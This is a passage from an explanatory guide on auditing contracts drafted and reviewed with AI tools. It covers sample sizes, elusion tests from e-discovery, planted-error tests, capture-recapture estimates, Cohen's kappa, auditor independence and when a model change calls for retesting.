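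The 1% limit assumes the re-reader catches every defect. If the re-reader finds only 60% of defects, the chance of spotting one in a given clause is 0.6p, and the limit rises to 1% / 0.6, or about 1.7%. The auditor can estimate the re-reader's detection rate by planting a few errors in the sample.

If the re-reader found three defects instead of none, the estimate would be 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%. Correcting for the 60% raises the estimate to 1.7%, with an interval of about 0.3% to 4.9%.

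The calculation also treats the clauses as independent. If all 300 came from five contracts, one unusually good set of instructions could explain the lack of errors, so it is better to take a few clauses from each of many contracts. Lijo notes this problem in his own test. His drafting model made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs, which puts its error rate below about 2.1%, but the briefs came from only 20 sets of company filings.

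A sample of clauses can't include a clause that is missing from the contract. The auditor should draw a second sample from the lists of what the parties agreed and what the law requires, and look for each item in the signed contract. Whoever rechecks either sample needs the negotiating emails and the full contract.

Reviewers can miss a large share of defects even when few remain. If they corrected 10 defects in 1,000 clauses and another 10 remain, only 1% of clauses are still defective, but the reviewers missed half of the defects.

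### What litigation teaches about sampling

American litigators have used this kind of sampling for years. Each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents, and its lawyers usually find them with keyword searches or software. In an elusion test, they then read a random sample of the documents they set aside. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* reports that one court found the test to be a reasonable and proportional way to check a keyword search.

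A 2023 order in a patent case shows both the value of the test and its weakness (FindLaw's *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*). Deal Genius read a sample of 2,397 discarded documents and found two relevant ones, a rate of 0.08%. At that rate, about 530 of all 662,502 discarded documents would be relevant. The other side then asked for one more search, using a few keywords and two people's names. The search found 28 documents, all relevant, and none had been in the sample.

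The special master, a lawyer the court had appointed to deal with the dispute, thought this raised questions about the test's reliability. But a random sample of 2,397 from the 662,502 documents would miss all 28 about 90% of the time. Sampling can estimate how many relevant documents remain, but a targeted search is much better at finding them. The special master ordered Deal Genius to review the results of another search.

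The estimate of 530 was also very rough because it rested on only two finds. Its 95% interval runs from about 70 to about 2,000 documents. Lawyers often choose a sample of about 2,400 because it gives a margin of error of two percentage points, a habit that *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls an "odd fixation". That margin is wide here, since 2% of 662,502 documents is about 13,000. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) says vendors and commentators greatly exaggerate the accuracy of such samples. It also objects to testing only the software while exempting manual review.

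*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from the e-discovery association ACEDS, warns that sampling only discarded documents can overstate how much a review found. It recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers marked as relevant or irrelevant. A contract auditor should similarly re-read some of the clauses that reviewers corrected, since a correction can introduce a new defect.

### Plant errors and count how many reviewers find

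An auditor can measure the miss rate directly by planting errors in drafts, because the auditor knows where those errors are. If the auditor plants 40 errors and the reviewers find 26, the miss rate is 35%. With only 40 errors, the 95% interval for the miss rate is wide, from roughly 22% to 50%.

The total can hide an important weakness. If half of the errors were false statements and half were omissions, the reviewers might have found 18 of the 20 false statements but only 8 of the 20 omissions. They would then need more help, such as a list of agreed terms, to find omissions, but hardly any to find false statements such as wrong figures.

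An auditor can also use the catch rate to estimate how many real defects remain. If the reviewers found 13 real defects in the same drafts, and real defects are as hard to find as planted ones, the drafts contained about 13 / 0.65 = 20, of which about seven remain. The interval for the catch rate gives a range of about four to 13 remaining defects.

But real defects are often harder to find than planted ones. In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), 12 AI models reviewed code for computer chips. On the same 42 designs, they missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones. Most planted bugs in such tests change one visible symbol, while the real ones were in code that language models wrote and that looked right throughout. Changing "30 days" to "300 days" in a contract would be a similarly easy test for a lawyer. A better test copies errors found in earlier AI drafts, such as a termination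 clause that gives no time to fix a breach.

A second expert should confirm that each planted error is a real error. Mahmud found that six of 120 supposedly faulty designs had no logic error, and those six accounted for half of the apparent misses. Reviewers should also get credit only if they identify the actual defect. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41%.

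The test needs sound clauses too, since a reviewer who objects to everything will find every planted error. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a test of checks on scientific code that used 65 planted defects and 69 harmless changes. Together, the checks stopped 64 of the defects. The researchers also compared AI models as the final reviewer. Each model caught 31 to 46 of the 47 defects that reached it and wrongly rejected 0 to 40 of the harmless changes. The three models that caught the most defects also rejected the most harmless changes.

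The researchers also repeated the test with one check switched off at a time. Without the final review, most of the defects got through. A hospital could do the same on test copies, for example by leaving out the AI reviewer to see whether people find the same errors without it.

Planted errors must be removed before anyone signs. It is safest to plant them in copies that nobody can send to the supplier. If errors go into a live draft, the auditor should list each one with the original wording, and the approval system should block signature until a second person has confirmed that every original clause has been restored.

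### What airports learned from planted threats

Airport security staff rarely see a real bomb in an X-ray image, so many airports use software that adds stored images of guns, knives and bombs to X-rays of passengers' bags. The software then tells the officer whether they found the planted threat. At many airports, EU rules require officers who score below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

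In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 professional screeners how realistic 600 of these images looked. The images came from a European airport where officers found 88% of planted threats. After adjusting for the extra missed images in the sample, the researchers found that 24% had visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe. In 26%, the scene itself was implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. At least one of these problems appeared in 34% of the images.

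Officers might therefore learn to look for badly made images instead of weapons, and the 88% may overstate how well they would find a real threat. Riz à Porta and colleagues still consider the method useful, because two-thirds of the images looked realistic.

Contract reviewers could learn similar tricks. If every planted error is a changed number, or every one arrives in the last week of the quarter, they will look for that pattern. The auditor should vary the kind and timing of errors, and have the drafting model write the faulty clause so that its style matches the rest of the document. Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert when real defects are rare, because it gives them a steady supply of errors to find and feedback on the ones they miss.

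### Estimate what remains from overlap

If two people review the same contract independently, their findings can show roughly how many defects neither found. Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 defects, the second finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second reviewer found six of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests a catch rate of one half. If the second reviewer's 10 defects are half of the total, there are 20. In general, the estimate is

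N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each reviewer found and m is the number both found. Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different defects, so about four remain.

Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many animals there are by marking some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have used it since 1992 for inspections, in which several people check a design or a list of requirements for defects. According to Takamatsu and colleagues, the first study covered 13 review sessions in which nobody knew the true number of defects. Later experiments used four documents with 15 to 29 known defects each, so researchers could compare the estimates with the actual numbers.

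*Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) explains that teams use the estimate to decide whether to stop inspecting, but that a good estimate needs at least four inspectors. The example shows why two are too few. With only six shared findings, the true total could easily be anywhere from 16, which would leave nothing to find, to about 25.

The estimate is too low if the reviewers tend to miss the same defects. Suppose both reviewers are lawyers, and the contract has another ten defects that only a pharmacist would recognise. The true total is 30, but the lawyers' lists don't change, so the estimate is still 20.

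False alarms raise the estimate. If two findings on each list weren't real defects, and only one reviewer reported each of them, the correct calculation would be 10 × 8 / 6, or about 13. Someone therefore has to check that the findings are real defects before calculating the estimate.

The estimate is also too high when reviewers have different expertise. A lawyer might find 12 defects and a pharmacist 10, with only one in common because they look for different things, which would imply an implausible total of 120. The method works best when two people have similar tasks, but a good review often needs people with different tasks. Auditors can make a separate estimate for each kind of defect that at least two people looked for.

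### Measure agreement beyond chance

Reviewers who mostly approve clauses will agree most of the time, whatever their skill. Suppose two reviewers each read the same 200 clauses:

| | Second reviewer flags the clause | Second reviewer doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags the clause | 10 | 15 |
| First reviewer doesn't | 15 | 160 |

They agree on 170 of the 200 clauses, or 85%, which sounds good. But each flagged 25 clauses, or 12.5%. If they had picked those clauses at random, they would still have agreed on 0.125² + 0.875², or about 78%. A measure called Cohen's kappa removes this agreement by luck:

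κ = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.31.

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The two reviewers' kappa of 0.31 means they achieved less than a third of the possible agreement beyond chance. They agreed on only ten of the 40 clauses that at least one of them flagged.

To find out why, the adjudicator should examine the 30 clauses that only one reviewer flagged. If most of these flags are correct, each reviewer is missing many defects. If most are wrong, the reviewers probably disagree about what counts as a defect, and the playbook may need clearer wording. If all 40 flags are correct, the overlap formula gives 25 × 25 / 10, or about 62 defective clauses, so both reviewers would have missed about 22.

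High agreement doesn't prove that the reviewers are right. Two lawyers who overlook the same clinical defects and flag the same legal ones would have a kappa of 1.

### Rare defects, shared blind spots and late harm

The worst defects are often too rare for a sample to catch. If one clause in 1,000 has a defect that could injure a patient, a random sample of 300 clauses has a 74% chance of containing none of these defects. To show with 95% confidence that a model has reached the 0.03% threshold from Lijo's rule for the hospital's liability clause, an auditor would need to check about 9,300 clauses and find no defects. That is far more clauses than a hospital would ever sign.

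Auditors make better use of their time by reading every clause of the most dangerous kinds. If the hospital signs 20 major software contracts a year, an auditor can re-read all 20 liability clauses in a few days. If all 20 are sound, that is good news about those contracts but weak evidence about the next one, because by the same formula as before, 20 clean clauses are compatible with a defect rate of up to 14%.

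A re-reader with the same training as the reviewers can also make a bad review look good. The 60% catch rate in the earlier calculation is an average over all kinds of defect. If the re-reader catches only 10% of defects in clinical definitions, finding none in 300 of those clauses would show only that their defect rate is below about 10%. Planted errors don't solve this if a lawyer invents them all, because the lawyer won't think of errors that only a clinician would notice.

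An audit at signature cannot fully predict what will happen when somebody relies on the contract years later, but small incidents can give an earlier indication. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends near-miss reports as one sign of whether oversight works. After a 20-minute outage that harmed nobody, the hospital could ask what it would have recovered if the outage had lasted two days. If the answer surprises the people who approved the contract, they have found a defect while there may still be time to renegotiate. They can also look for the same wording in other contracts.

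### Who should audit

The auditor shouldn't belong to the team that drafts the contracts, reviews them or runs the AI tool. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* sets a similar condition for reviewers and suggests checking reporting lines and a register of conflicts of interest to see whether it is met. A supplier's own test of its drafting tool is useful but isn't an audit. A manager whose budget depends on fast approvals also has a reason to prefer good results.

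Annex 22, a draft European rule on AI in drug manufacturing, offers a useful model for keeping the test secret. According to QbD Group's *Inside the EudraLex Annex 22*, people who train a model shouldn't have access to its test data, and a log should record everyone who does. If that isn't possible, a person who has seen the data should work alongside someone who hasn't. In an audit of contract review, the list of planted errors needs the same protection from reviewers and from whoever writes the model's instructions. Annex 22 doesn't cover contracts and was still a draft in mid-2026. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the European Medicines Agency was reconsidering the draft's ban on language models in critical manufacturing work.

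Auditors need relevant knowledge as well as independence. For the hospital's contract, the audit team should include a lawyer from outside the department and a clinician who didn't review the draft. Two hospitals could audit each other's contracts if their confidentiality terms allow it. At five minutes a clause, re-reading 300 clauses takes 25 hours and costs £2,500 at £100 an hour.

The auditors also need a way to reach someone who can stop the use of a drafting tool. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends practising and timing this process. A hospital might find that its lawyers can stop using the tool immediately, but that managers in six departments have their own subscriptions.

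### When a change requires a new test

The results of an audit apply to one combination of model, instructions, source documents, reviewers and type of contract. The organisation should test again when:

- the supplier replaces or updates the model
- somebody changes the instructions, the playbook or the library of past contracts in a way that could affect what the model writes
- the team starts to use the tool for a new kind of contract
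- the reviewers, their checklist or the AI reviewer change

Correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions doesn't justify a full audit. Unannounced model updates are harder to deal with, but the team can run a fixed set of drafting requests every month and have a lawyer compare the results. Narayanan and Singh likewise suggest repeated tests to see whether updates make a model's drafting better or worse.

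A small monthly test will detect only large changes. If two of 100 clauses were defective in March and eight of 100 in April, a difference that large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in ten. The hospital should treat the increase as a warning and investigate if the clauses cover drug doses, but it could reasonably wait for May's results if they come from confidentiality letters.

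Draft Annex 22 also calls for controls on changes, monitoring of the model's performance and, where necessary, human review, according to RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI*. After a major change, the cautious course is to check everything again and return to sampling only when the results justify it.

Garfield.Law, the first AI-only law firm authorised by the SRA, started in this way. It uses AI to help people recover unpaid debts. Its founder, Philip Young, said he was checking all the documents the system generated after its launch, and planned to move to a "risk-based sampling approach" once he was confident in them (Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*). He accepted that checking everything himself wouldn't be practical if the service grew quickly, Law Gazette reports. The SRA also expected closer oversight during the launch.

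If Garfield or a hospital switches to a new model, clean results from the old one shouldn't count towards the 300 clauses needed to show a defect rate below 1%. The reviewers also need a new test, with planted errors copied from the new model's mistakes. A team that found 65% of the old model's errors may find a much smaller share of the new model's errors if the new model no longer makes the obvious ones.
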